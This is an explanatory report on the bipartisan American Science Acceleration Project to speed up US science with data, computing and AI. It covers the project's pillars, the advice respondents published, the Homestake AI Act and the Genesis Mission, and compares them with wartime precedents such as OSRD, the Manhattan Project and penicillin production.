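# The American Science Acceleration Project and the Wartime and Cold War Precedents for Mobilizing Science

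## What the American Science Acceleration Project proposes

The American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) is a bipartisan initiative of United States senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who want to make American science "ten times faster by 2030", chiefly through data, computing and artificial intelligence (AI). ASAP is not a law, an agency or a budget. It began in March 2025 as a statement of aims with a list of supporters, and two months later the senators asked the public what legislation they should write.

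The federal government has mobilised science on a large scale before, and advocates of a new push tend to cite the same few examples. During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under the engineer Vannevar Bush, ran most American military research by contract, and the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb. In his 1945 report to the President, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, Bush argued for federal support of basic research in peacetime. Construction of the interstate highways began in the 1950s, and the Apollo programme put the first people on the Moon in 1969. How closely any of these resembles the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) depends on what ASAP is, and its sponsors have left much of that open.

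### The announcement and the five pillars

Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, founded the Senate's AI Caucus in 2019 with Rob Portman, then a Republican senator, and still co-chairs it, according to *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Heinrich's office. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, is also a co-chair, according to his office's *Rounds Introduces Artificial Intelligence Policy Package*.

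The two senators announced ASAP on 14 March 2025, according to Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who supported the initiative in RealClearPolicy's *America's Innovation Slowdown Is in Crisis*. Some later accounts, including one by SPARC, a group that campaigns for open access to research, put the launch in June 2025. But the senators had released the initiative's request for information on 5 May, and by June it was about to close.

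Heinrich and Rounds arrange their aims under five headings, or pillars, on the initiative's own web page, the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*:

- Data: the United States should have the world's largest collection of scientific data, on platforms that are secure and work with one another. That means putting existing data into a form that AI systems can use, and building the means to collect new data at scale.
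- Computing: American researchers should have access to the world's largest supply of advanced computing, with the networks and the electricity to run it.
- AI: developers should build scientific "copilots", assistants that take over routine tasks and leave scientists free for work that needs human ingenuity.
- Collaboration: people from different disciplines, in all parts of the country, should find it easier to work together.
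- Process: regulators should simplify their procedures and adopt automated testing with AI, so that products reach the market sooner while exceeding current standards of safety and efficacy.

Under the last heading, the senators call for the capacity to bring vaccines and therapeutics to market in weeks or months instead of years. *Heinrich, Rounds Seeking Public Input on Initiative to Accelerate Advancements*, the press release that Senator Martin Heinrich's office issued with the request for information, lists three more specific results that the nation should be able to achieve. Patients would get life-saving therapies in months. Fusion reactors that produce more energy than they consume would supply the electrical grid before 2030, alongside new kinds of conventional nuclear plant. Affordable superconductors, which carry current without loss, would be used in energy and transport.

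The senators call for an investment "equally ambitious" to the interstate highways, but they left the amount, the source of the funds and the body that would spend them to be decided later.

Besides copilots, the AI pillar covers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Heinrich and Rounds write that the country will "set the stage" for its responsible development and use. Kraprayoon, who supports the project, rejected "vague promises" of a future led by such systems and argued for tools that scientists can use now on particular problems. The disagreement matters for the project's design because equipping human researchers would require different spending from preparing for AI to do most of the research itself.

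### The endorsers

The page lists 81 supporting organisations. The universities include Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Florida and several in the sponsors' home states. Scientific and professional societies also signed up, including the American Chemical Society and IEEE-USA, an engineers' association. So did most of the large American AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and chipmakers such as AMD, Cerebras and Intel. Several of these companies sell the computing and models that the country would buy under the second and third pillars, so their support is weak evidence that the plan would work.

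Groups that work on the risks of AI also endorsed the project. They include Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both lobby for rules on AI, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy organisation best known for its concern with catastrophic risks. In *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, the Action Fund backed "bold, responsible investments" in AI and computing that also safeguard national security, and named biosecurity among the problems that AI might help to solve.

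The endorsers had different ideas of what they were endorsing. The senators collected their statements in *What Leaders Are Saying About the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Fred Humphries of Microsoft wrote about moving faster than China, while Kathryn Verona of the Task Force on American Innovation, a coalition that lobbies for federal research budgets, wrote about the need for federal funding of basic science. Nancy Amato, who chaired the board of the Computing Research Association, tied her support to the unfulfilled promises of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that authorised large increases in research spending. In *CRA Endorses the American Science Acceleration Project*, the association called ASAP a "campaign", which was a fair description at that stage because there was no bill for endorsers to commit to.

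### The request for information

A request for information (RFI) is a public call for written advice. Federal agencies issue them routinely, but the *ASAP Request for Information* came from the offices of Senators Heinrich and Rounds, which meant to draft legislation. The senators invited any American person or organisation to answer as many of ten questions as they liked by 30 June 2025, and accepted updates afterwards. They also asked for ideas for public and private action that would need no new law.

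Five of the questions concern the whole initiative. The senators asked how the country should speed up science and what Congress, the administration, industry, universities and civil society should each do (question 1), and what infrastructure scientists need and how to pay for building and running it (question 2). Question 3 is about ways of working that hand some tasks to AI while "keeping human scientists at the center", and question 4 is about measurement. In question 5, the senators asked for "grand challenge" problems to steer the effort, with numerical targets if possible, such as cutting the time to bring a new drug to market from ten years to one.

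Each of the other five questions covers one pillar, and an appendix breaks them into smaller questions. The senators ask what stops researchers from sharing valuable data, how to reward those who contribute to datasets, and how American public computing compares with that of other nations. They also ask whether better modelling could replace slow or expensive experiments. Their questions on "process" cover patents, peer review, how funding agencies sponsor research, and the use of AI inside health agencies. The sponsors had decided little in advance, since they were still asking about funding, institutions and measures of success, which a finished proposal would specify.

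The two offices keep the replies private, so outsiders can read only those that respondents chose to publish and cannot check how well a later bill reflects the advice as a whole. Heinrich and Rounds said the feedback would guide legislation in the same Congress, which ends in January 2027. They introduced the first such bill, the Homestake AI Act, on 15 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026).

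### What "ten times faster" could mean

The headline goal has at least two readings. It could refer to how many useful findings American scientists make in a year, or to how long one finding takes to become a product. The senators use the first reading when they speak of making "science" ten times faster and when they ask, in question 4, for measures of "the speed of scientific innovation". They use the second in their drug example and in question 10, where they ask what would cut the time "from discovery to deployment" by a factor of ten.

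The rate of discovery and the time a discovery takes to reach the public can change independently. If laboratories identified ten times as many promising drugs each year, but each drug still needed a decade of development, patients would see no difference until the mid-2030s. Conversely, a regulator could halve the time to approval without anyone discovering anything new.

The senators acknowledge in question 4 that they have not yet worked out how to measure progress, asking which metrics exist and which need to be created. Kraprayoon used productivity growth as a sign of scientific progress and noted that it had slowed from 3.2 per cent a year in the 1950s to 1.8 per cent. The sponsors can hardly mean productivity growth, since ten times the present rate would be 18 per cent a year. Without a baseline for 2025, nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether the country has met the goal or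 come close.

The White House set a lower target in November 2025 when it launched the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme under the Energy Department. The programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the announcement carried by Brookhaven National Laboratory. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7 per cent a year, while a tenfold rise between March 2025 and the end of 2030 requires nearly 50 per cent a year.

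The argument that such growth is possible rests on what AI has already done. Heinrich and Rounds wrote in their May press release that AI methods had demonstrated "10- to 50-fold improvements" in drug design, materials screening and clean-energy development, but they cited no study. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing private data and has endorsed ASAP, gave a wider range of 10 to 1,000 times. Unlike the senators, it specified that the speed-ups are in the computational steps of this work.

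The qualification changes the arithmetic. Take a process that lasts one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of it that a new tool can accelerate, by a factor of *s*. The accelerated part now takes *p*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The speed-up of the whole is therefore

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up. If, purely for illustration, computational design takes up two years of a ten-year drug programme and AI makes it 50 times faster, the top of the senators' range, design shrinks to about two weeks. The other eight years stay the same, so the whole programme takes 8.04 years, a speed-up of 1.24 times. Even better AI would barely help, because the programme would still last eight years if design took no time at all.

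The table gives the length of the same ten-year programme, in years, for other assumptions about the share of time that AI can compress.

| Share of the time that AI can compress | That part 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Cutting ten years to one requires at least 90 per cent of the time to be compressible, and at 90 per cent the compressible part must shrink to almost nothing. If that part speeds up 50-fold, it must make up about 92 per cent of the original time, and if it speeds up only tenfold, it must make up all of it. The promise of therapies "in months" is harder to meet, because a tenfold cut in ten years still leaves a full year. Reaching six months would require at least 95 per cent of the time to be compressible.

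The formula treats the stages as fixed, but better design might produce drugs that fail less often in clinical trials, saving years that companies now spend on failed candidates. Better models might also make some experiments unnecessary, a possibility the senators ask about in the appendix to the RFI, and this would raise *p*. But a 50-fold gain in computation does not prove that either will happen in trials or laboratories. Dean Ball, who endorsed ASAP while at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, similarly expected AI to supply "radically more ideas to test" and warned that the country would miss the benefit unless the capacity to run experiments grew too.

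Much of the acceleration thus depends on the fifth pillar, process, where the obstacles are trials, permits, factories and funding cycles. Critics also see the greatest risk there. In *Ten times faster is not 10 times better*, an editorial in *Science*, Alondra Nelson (2025) of the Institute for Advanced Study welcomed the initiative as a hopeful sign at a time of federal research cuts but objected to making speed its organising aim. Nelson argued that American drug companies succeed because of strict safety standards, since approval by the Food and Drug Administration makes others trust their products. Heinrich and Rounds promise to exceed current standards but have not explained how a regulator could learn in months about harms that take years to appear in patients.

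Nelson's other objection is that AI models trained on the existing literature may steer researchers towards small advances and away from findings that overturn accepted ideas. The editorial's example is Barbara McClintock's work on genes that move within the genome, which other scientists at first rejected because it contradicted what they believed. On this argument, science could produce ten times as many findings but fewer of the most important ones.

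Mathematics is a test case for research whose pace is set almost entirely by thinking. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The problem asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down, and it had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). An internal OpenAI system proved that smooth motion can break down. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

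Dividing 90 years by 88 hours would not give a valid speed-up, because nobody worked on the problem continuously and the 88 hours exclude the time spent building the model. Still, the case shows that AI can do more than fill in small gaps, which answers part of Nelson's worry. The drug example differs greatly because the proof needed no cell cultures, patients or permits, and a computer could check it. In the formula, *p* was close to 1 for the proof. It is far lower for a medicine or a fusion plant, and the senators chose their three promised results from fields like these.

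### The precedents the senators cite

Heinrich and Rounds' main historical precedent for ASAP is the interstate highway system. On the ASAP page, they recall that the country invested in the interstates in the 1950s for the sake of commerce and national defence, and they call for a "superhighway for science" in this decade. In the May press release, they wrote of matching the scale of the interstate build-out. Rounds also cited the moon landing in that release, speaking of American challenges "from building the interstate highway system to landing on the moon". In the appendix to the RFI, the senators ask what lessons the development of the internet holds for a democratic AI research ecosystem.

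The highway system and the Moon landing were different kinds of project. A highway is shared infrastructure that the government builds for many users without deciding where they will drive. The Moon landing programme had a deadline and one defined technical result that everyone could recognise. ASAP has elements of both. Four of its five pillars describe resources or conditions for scientists in general, so the highway comparison fits most of the proposal better. The target of putting fusion power on the grid before 2030 is closer to the Moon landing.

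The ASAP page, the RFI and the press release of May 2025 do not mention the Manhattan Project or Vannevar Bush. Neither do the endorsers' statements that Heinrich's office collected, or the announcement of the senators' first ASAP bill, the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Expedite Scientific Research on Diseases*. In a speech on AI in October 2025, Rounds talked of an arms race and of China as an adversary. A wartime parallel would have suited the speech, but The Ripon Society's account of it, *Rounds Details Urgent AI Competition with China* (2025), does not mention the Manhattan Project.

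Both senators have spoken of the Manhattan Project on other occasions. Rounds mentioned it on 13 September 2023, eighteen months before ASAP, in opening remarks to a closed meeting of senators and technology executives. According to the prepared text obtained by Fox News, he noted that advances in AI had inspired calls for "a new Manhattan-like project", and asked whether the original could have happened had the country not taken in Albert Einstein and other foreign scientists. His remark was more about welcoming talent than about organising research. Heinrich had mentioned the project earlier, in his first speech on the Senate floor. According to the *Transcript* from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, he described it as part of New Mexico's history because it had brought the Los Alamos laboratory to the state. He used President Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing as his model of national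 ambition, and applied it to climate change.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project entered the debate about AI and science mainly from the executive branch. President Trump cited the Manhattan Project and Apollo in a letter to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 March 2025, twelve days after the senators' announcement. The letter appears in the White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026). The announcement of the Genesis Mission that November also cited both projects.

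## What respondents advised and what followed

The respondents who published their advice to the two Senate offices were mostly research organisations, academics and associations arguing for particular policies. They are not a representative sample, so their advice can't show how common any view was among the private replies. They disagree about what holds American science back, and how a law should allocate money depends on who is right.

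### Funding, computing and data

Writing for the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents large research universities, Hourihan (2025) argued in *The American Science Acceleration Project* that AI may eventually speed up discovery, but only if the country keeps its research base. Specialists in each field have to choose the questions, supply the data and judge whether an AI tool's answer is right. The government still pays for most basic research, which produces knowledge that anyone can use. Hourihan therefore put continued federal support for research across all disciplines ahead of any new programme.

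The most specific request was for computing. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a pilot programme that connects researchers with computing, datasets and training from public and private partners. Hourihan asked Congress to make it permanent and fund it at $440 million a year. Part of that capacity could go to small models specialised for particular sciences, which industry may have little reason to build. Hourihan also wanted federal agencies to fund teams of experts to find the most valuable datasets in universities, convert them into a form AI can use, and draw up a "wish list" of the data each discipline lacks.

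The AAU's members would receive much of this money, and Hourihan cited AI projects on their campuses but no evidence that more computing leads to more discoveries. The senators also wanted new ways to measure the speed of science, and the response is stronger on this question. Several federal offices, including the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, already study how science progresses and could track new drug treatments, start-ups and the hiring of young scientists. Hourihan warned that budget cuts and staff losses threatened this work.

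### Automated laboratories and the place of scientists

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to Senators Heinrich and Rounds Regarding the American Science Acceleration Project* that slow experiments are the main obstacle, especially in materials science. A new material's behavior depends on its structure, how it was made and the conditions of use, in ways that are hard to simulate. Researchers therefore make and test thousands of samples to find one that works.

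The Center's remedy is the self-driving laboratory, where AI chooses the next experiment, robots carry it out, and the result guides the choice after that. New materials often take a decade or more to reach the market, which discourages private investors from building such laboratories. The Center proposed that the government step in through three channels:

- a competition run by ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk research
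- dedicated organisations that would develop open hardware and software
- more money for national laboratories whose equipment outside scientists can use

Hourihan also wanted a federally funded consortium on autonomous laboratories, but cautioned that robotics, instruments and the connections between machines still posed serious technical problems. These laboratories automate physical experiments, which faster computation does not speed up. They can run overnight and waste fewer samples, but they cannot shorten tests that require a fixed amount of time, such as a year-long durability test.

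The Center also objected to the senators' wish to keep human scientists "at the center" of discovery, because a scientist who has to approve each step can become the slowest part of the process. It cited the history of weather forecasting in the United States, which after the Second World War became the first country to use computer forecasts as the starting point for its national predictions. Many early forecasts were poor, but relying on them every day forced meteorologists, mathematicians and computer scientists to improve the models together. Meteorologists moved to designing models and interpreting results, and the country led the field for decades.

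Weather forecasting is an unusually favourable case because each forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days, so errors come to light quickly and often. A mistaken prediction about a drug's long-term effects could go undetected for years, and a laboratory that removed people from the process would need some other way to catch it.

The Center used the later history of forecasting to argue that buying more computing is not enough. The American weather agency, NOAA, devotes twice as much computing to daily forecasts as to research. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts devotes about five times as much to research as to daily operations, and its forecasts are routinely better. The Center blames the American decline on underinvestment in computing for research, and adds that NOAA, the Navy and the Air Force run incompatible software and duplicate one another's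 work. These causes are hard to separate because there are so few forecasting services to compare. The Center does not recommend the European ratio for every field, since self-driving laboratories might need most of their computing for running experiments.

It also recommends that Congress fund structured databases like the Materials Project, which has Energy Department support and offers computed properties of tens of thousands of materials to more than 620,000 registered users. It suggests that Congress try to cut the time from discovery to deployment tenfold by combining a few "moonshots" in the slowest fields with many smaller gains elsewhere. And it recommends that federal surveys track how many laboratories adopt AI and how well researchers can use it.

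### Unreliable tools and the measurement of progress

Measuring adoption is useful only if the tools work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Kraprayoon works, considered the unpredictable failures of AI tools a barrier in their own right. Its *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project RFI* recommends federal investment in more transparent, reliable and secure AI, a public-private consortium to develop ways to check AI systems, and rapid grants for new researchers. IAPS also made the commercial argument that scientists abroad would be more likely to choose American systems if those systems were dependable.

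AI has improved greatly since IAPS wrote in mid-2025. But chemists and biologists rarely have an equivalent of the computer check that confirmed the Navier–Stokes proof, so they still have to look for errors even when a system makes far fewer of them. Data & Society's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) Request for Information* (2025), which draws on the institute's continuing research in scientific laboratories, points out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so repeating a study exactly may not reproduce its result. Data & Society wanted agencies to require researchers to disclose their prompts and settings.

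Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the sharpest challenge to the senators' plan. In Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), they argued that further incentives to adopt AI could slow science and that researchers already had strong reasons to use it. They cited a 2024 study in which scientists who adopted AI published 67 per cent more papers than their peers, received three times as many citations and became team leaders four years earlier. Adoption across 20 fields had quadrupled in a decade without a federal programme to encourage it. The study does not establish that AI caused the success, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner, but young researchers can still see that those who use AI tend to do better.

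Kapoor and Narayanan then separated production from progress. The numbers of papers and researchers have grown enormously, but several indicators suggest that discovery has not kept pace:

- A smaller share of papers and patents is "disruptive" on an index that uses citations to judge whether a work displaced earlier work or built on it.
- Nobel Prizes increasingly go to discoveries made decades ago.
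- The introduction of new concepts and terms in the literature has stagnated since the early 2000s.
- Scientists rate recent advances as about as important as those of earlier decades, although research now consumes far more resources.

None of these indicators is conclusive. If the number of routine papers grows, the disruptive share can fall while the number of disruptive papers holds steady. Nobel committees may also be working through a backlog. Together, the indicators still count against using the number of papers to measure the tenfold goal.

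The pair's best evidence that AI can do harm is their own collection of errors found in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A common error is leakage, in which researchers let the data reserved for testing a model influence its training, which inflates its measured accuracy. They also cited a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool. The 600 papers show that ordinary peer review misses these mistakes in many disciplines, but they do not give an error rate for all research that uses AI.

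Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that accurate prediction can be mistaken for understanding. Astronomers once predicted the motion of the planets well with models that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The warning applies to a model that predicts the properties of molecules without explaining them. It applies less to a system that produces proofs, because a proof shows why a result holds.

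Their recommendations would redirect the project rather than end it. They say Congress should pay for training, quality control and studies that repeat earlier work, and should fund research on questions that current AI cannot address. They say it should also support research into which uses of AI lead to discoveries. In this they differ from the Center for Data Innovation, which would count adoption as a sign of success.

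They also appear to contradict Hourihan, who calls access to computing a pressing need, by denying that researchers lack access to AI tools. Much of that conflict disappears when running a model is distinguished from training one. A biologist can run an existing model cheaply, but a university group that wants to train its own needs far more computing than a cloud company's free allowance provides. Congress could fund NAIRR and also require the projects that use it to meet standards for testing and disclosure.

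### Nelson's objections and the sponsors' questions

While the consultation was still open, Nelson argued in *Science* that speed would worsen existing weaknesses in the American research system, including unequal access and public distrust. The proposal seemed to Nelson to treat acceleration as mainly a technical matter. Besides warning about drug safety and incremental research, Nelson made a more political argument about who takes part in science and who benefits.

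The Human Genome Project accelerated discoveries worldwide, but it also showed that scientists must take more care to respect people who refuse to share their data, to protect privacy and to compensate those who contribute. Present computing systems favour established researchers at elite institutions, and poorer institutions may be unable to prepare their data for AI even if they get access to the machines. Nelson would start by spreading these capabilities. The editorial also calls for collaboration with people outside universities, such as farmers, who could combine their own ways of predicting the weather with satellite data.

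Nelson's remaining concern was who would control the results. The internet's precursor and GPS came from public investment and benefited a wide market. The developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, shared their results openly, and other researchers and companies built on them. A faster system would lose much of this benefit if a few companies controlled its findings.

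The sponsors had raised several of these subjects themselves. The RFI from the Offices of Senators Heinrich and Rounds includes questions on the role of human scientists, rewards for sharing data and democratic access to AI research, and their wider plan contains a promise on safety, so they were not thinking only about speed. But asking for advice does not commit the senators to following it, and they set no target for access, safety or trust comparable to the headline target.

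Nelson also misdescribed the division of labour, writing in the editorial that ASAP treats scientists as "copilots" for AI. The Office of Senator Martin Heinrich gives that role to the AI. This weakens the suggestion that ASAP would demote researchers, but a helpful AI assistant can still influence what they study. Kapoor and Narayanan's Princeton University response provides some evidence of this from an analysis of six scientific fields, in which research that used AI shifted towards problems with plentiful data and away from work that raised new questions or advanced theory. Because the finding concerns researchers' choice of topics, it supports Nelson's fear of narrower science better than the claim that AI would have rejected McClintock's discovery.

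### The Homestake AI Act

A little over a year after the consultation closed, Rounds and Heinrich introduced the first bill to draw on the replies. It covers only a small part of the data pillar. Under the U.S. Senate's *Homestake AI Act of 2026* (2026), the Secretary of Energy would set up a programme to collect organisms from extreme environments and sequence their whole genomes. The programme would also record their metabolites, the small molecules the organisms make and use.

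The Secretary would have 180 days to choose at least five sites. At least one would have to be a mine or former mine more than 4,500 feet deep that houses an underground science facility. The Sanford Underground Research Facility, in the old Homestake gold mine in Rounds's home state, fits that description, and its director welcomed the chance to take part. In choosing sites, the Secretary would consider unusual heat or pressure, the risk of destruction before 2050, and the chance of finding organisms that could help treat cancer, diabetes or dementia.

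According to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, the Gila monster inspired the bill. This desert lizard can live on a few meals a year because a hormone in its venom slows digestion. The discovery of that hormone helped lead to the diabetes drug Ozempic. The example is a reasonable argument for studying unusual animals, but it is little evidence that research can move faster, because any drug candidate would still have to go through the usual development and trials.

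Josh New of SeedAI, a group that supports the bill, offered a better argument. He attributed AlphaFold's success to the decades researchers had spent building its dataset, and said the bill would start the same process for genomes. But the analogy is imperfect because AlphaFold's developers could train it on proteins whose structures scientists had already measured, while a genome sequence alone does not reveal what most of its genes do. The metabolite data and annotations that the bill requires would help supply that information, and their quality may matter more than the number of species.

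The bill would not pay anyone to build an AI system. Outside its title, it mentions artificial intelligence only once, in a list of industries with which the Secretary may coordinate. It does require data to be in standard formats so that researchers can find, combine and reuse it, much as the Center for Data Innovation had advised for scientific databases in general.

Access would be narrower than Nelson wanted. Anyone in the United States could use the database, but the Secretary would have to prevent it from being shared with adversary nations or foreign persons as far as practicable. The physical samples could not leave the country. A working group would coordinate with similar projects in allied countries, including Japan, Britain and European Union members, though the restriction on foreign persons could make that cooperation awkward.

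The bill authorises "such sums as are necessary" without naming an amount. An authorisation only permits spending, so the appropriations committees would have to provide the money separately. A new foundation could accept contributions in kind from companies. The Secretary would have a year to plan a storage facility for the samples, in a place able to withstand earthquakes, wildfires or meteor strikes, but the bill does not require it to be built. Collection would stop five years after enactment, so even if the bill became law in December 2026, it could continue until December 2031, a year after the deadline for making science ten times faster.

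Congress had also seen the idea before, in a 2026 bill called America's Living Library Act, which would provide for sequencing animals, plants, fungi and microbes on public lands. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) lists the bill, which reflects the commission's recommendations.

The U.S. Senate referred the Homestake bill, S. 4991, to its Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. There was no sign of a hearing or vote by early December 2026. Unless both chambers pass the bill, alone or within a larger package, before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

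### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission has moved much faster because President Trump could start it by executive order, using existing agencies and laboratories. Like ASAP, it emphasises data, computing and AI for science. ASAP came first, but that does not show it led to Genesis, and the White House did not mention the senators' project when it expanded the mission in July 2026. The clearest link runs from Genesis to ASAP, through the Homestake bill's requirement that its genome programme be consistent with the goals of Genesis.

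Progress in both efforts is hard to measure. The Energy Department aims to double productivity in ten years, but the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the goal as doubling the country's research and development output. A government could double output by doubling spending, without raising productivity, which is the output per dollar or per scientist.

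In that July announcement, the White House reported more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government had selected 278 projects. The agencies' commitments would include research awards, datasets and facilities, so they do not amount to $5 billion in new appropriations. Researchers would share data, computing and AI tools through a platform the Energy Department built.

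The projects belong to a programme of national challenges, some of which resemble the respondents' advice to the senators. Four agencies plan autonomous laboratories that scientists could operate from anywhere in the country. The Energy Department intends to design materials through a repeated cycle of prediction, synthesis and measurement, similar to the Center for Data Innovation's proposal. Other challenges cover childhood cancer, the electrical grid and more than 150 petabytes of space data. Genesis also includes military work, which ASAP's five pillars do not, including faster design and certification of nuclear weapons parts.

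Congress has been less generous than the agencies. Both chambers rejected the White House's 2027 budget request of $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). In November, Senate appropriators proposed capping funding for Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. That is less than two-fifths of the request and slightly more than the $440 million a year that Hourihan wanted for NAIRR alone. The final figure was still undecided in early December, when the department was running at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December.

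Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing and access to their models. These help researchers who need them but cannot pay for salaries, instruments or laboratory supplies. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, told Wilkinson that a lack of funding limited the mission's impact and that it could not succeed at the intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. He also said that, a year after the mission began, preparing existing datasets for AI still required a huge effort.

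It is disputed whether Genesis adds to American research or takes from other parts of it. On the day of the July summit, the White House's senior science adviser said that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Lawmakers questioned the adviser about the cuts. Gil has rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, and has argued publicly for additional investment.

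Genesis could displace other work even without a formal transfer between accounts. If an agency's total budget shrinks while it keeps its commitment to the mission, its other programmes have to absorb the cut. Hourihan's advice to protect the research base applies here because the mission's AI tools depend on data and expertise from those programmes.

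## The wartime research office and the Manhattan Project

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). He also had an institutional reason for the comparison, since the Energy Department and its national laboratories grew partly out of that project.

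The Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological competition between the United States and China, has made a similar appeal. In *AI-for-Science*, two of its staff, Stewart and Maykish, called for a "Manhattan Project for the AI Era" that would connect national laboratories, supercomputers, datasets and private companies in one platform. The platform would be shared infrastructure for the whole American research system, whereas the Manhattan Project had one purpose, to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. The name conveys the scale and urgency they want but offers little guidance on how to run the effort.

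### Five questions for any precedent

Five questions help to judge how far a past programme can guide a new one:

- Can anyone check whether the programme succeeded, and how soon?
- Who will use the result, and do they have a choice?
- Who pays, and how much?
- Which body has the authority to set priorities and settle disputes?
- Was the underlying science ready when the push began?

Several of these overlap with the criteria in Stine's (2009) report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Stine compared funding, the sense of threat, the clarity of the goal and the customer for the technology.

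### How OSRD worked

The Manhattan Project began inside a much broader research effort. In June 1940, as France fell to Germany, Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a short proposal to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee that month, with eight members including Bush, and paid for it from his discretionary funds. A year later he made it part of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which had money from Congress, a medical research committee and the power to develop devices as well as study them.

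In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022), economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat reconstruct how the wartime research office worked. Civilian specialists worked out most weapons projects with military officers. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision, immediately if the matter was urgent. His direct access to Roosevelt strengthened his position against rival agencies, though he used it sparingly.

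OSRD's main tool was the research contract. Except in agriculture, the federal government had paid for little research outside its own laboratories. Bush's staff wrote contracts that set a problem and a date for a final report but left the method to the researcher. Most ran for about six months, and both sides understood that good work would earn an extension. Contractors usually started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

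Several companies refused an early clause that let the government decide who would own their inventions, so the committee gave industrial contractors the first right to patent and kept a free licence for military use. The government usually kept the patents from the big university laboratories, where it had paid for much of the equipment and staff.

Annual spending rose from $6.2 million in the year to June 1941 to $167.5 million four years later, according to *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021). The total was $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars, across some 2,500 contracts. The ten largest university contractors received over 60 per cent of it, including 23 per cent for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), mainly for radar, and 17 per cent for the California Institute of Technology, mainly for rockets. Bush's staff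 favoured institutions that could start with the fewest new people and buildings, and accepted that others would complain. This way of choosing would be hard to combine with the aim of ASAP's sponsors to involve researchers in all parts of the country.

Owens (1994) argues in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* that the approach also weakened public control. OSRD managed research from Washington while private contractors carried it out, which let the country mobilise quickly. But such arrangements multiplied after the war and civilian oversight failed to keep up, which disappointed Bush himself.

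### Penicillin

The penicillin programme is the wartime programme closest to ASAP's medical aims. Alexander Fleming had found by 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and an Oxford team under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified the active substance ten years later. The team could not make enough for human tests in wartime Britain, so Florey went to the United States for help in 1941.

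OSRD's medical committee backed two routes to making penicillin. Chemists at nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture tried to work out the molecule's structure and synthesise it. Meanwhile, one of the department's laboratories looked for ways to get more penicillin from the mould, and drug companies worked on production.

For the mould route, the committee acted mostly as a broker. It persuaded Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, all reluctant at first, to invest their own money, passed information between them, and negotiated waivers from antitrust rules. Hospitals received scarce early supplies free in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. Once the results looked good, another agency, the War Production Board, recruited 20 firms to mass-produce penicillin and helped them with materials, expertise and some funding.

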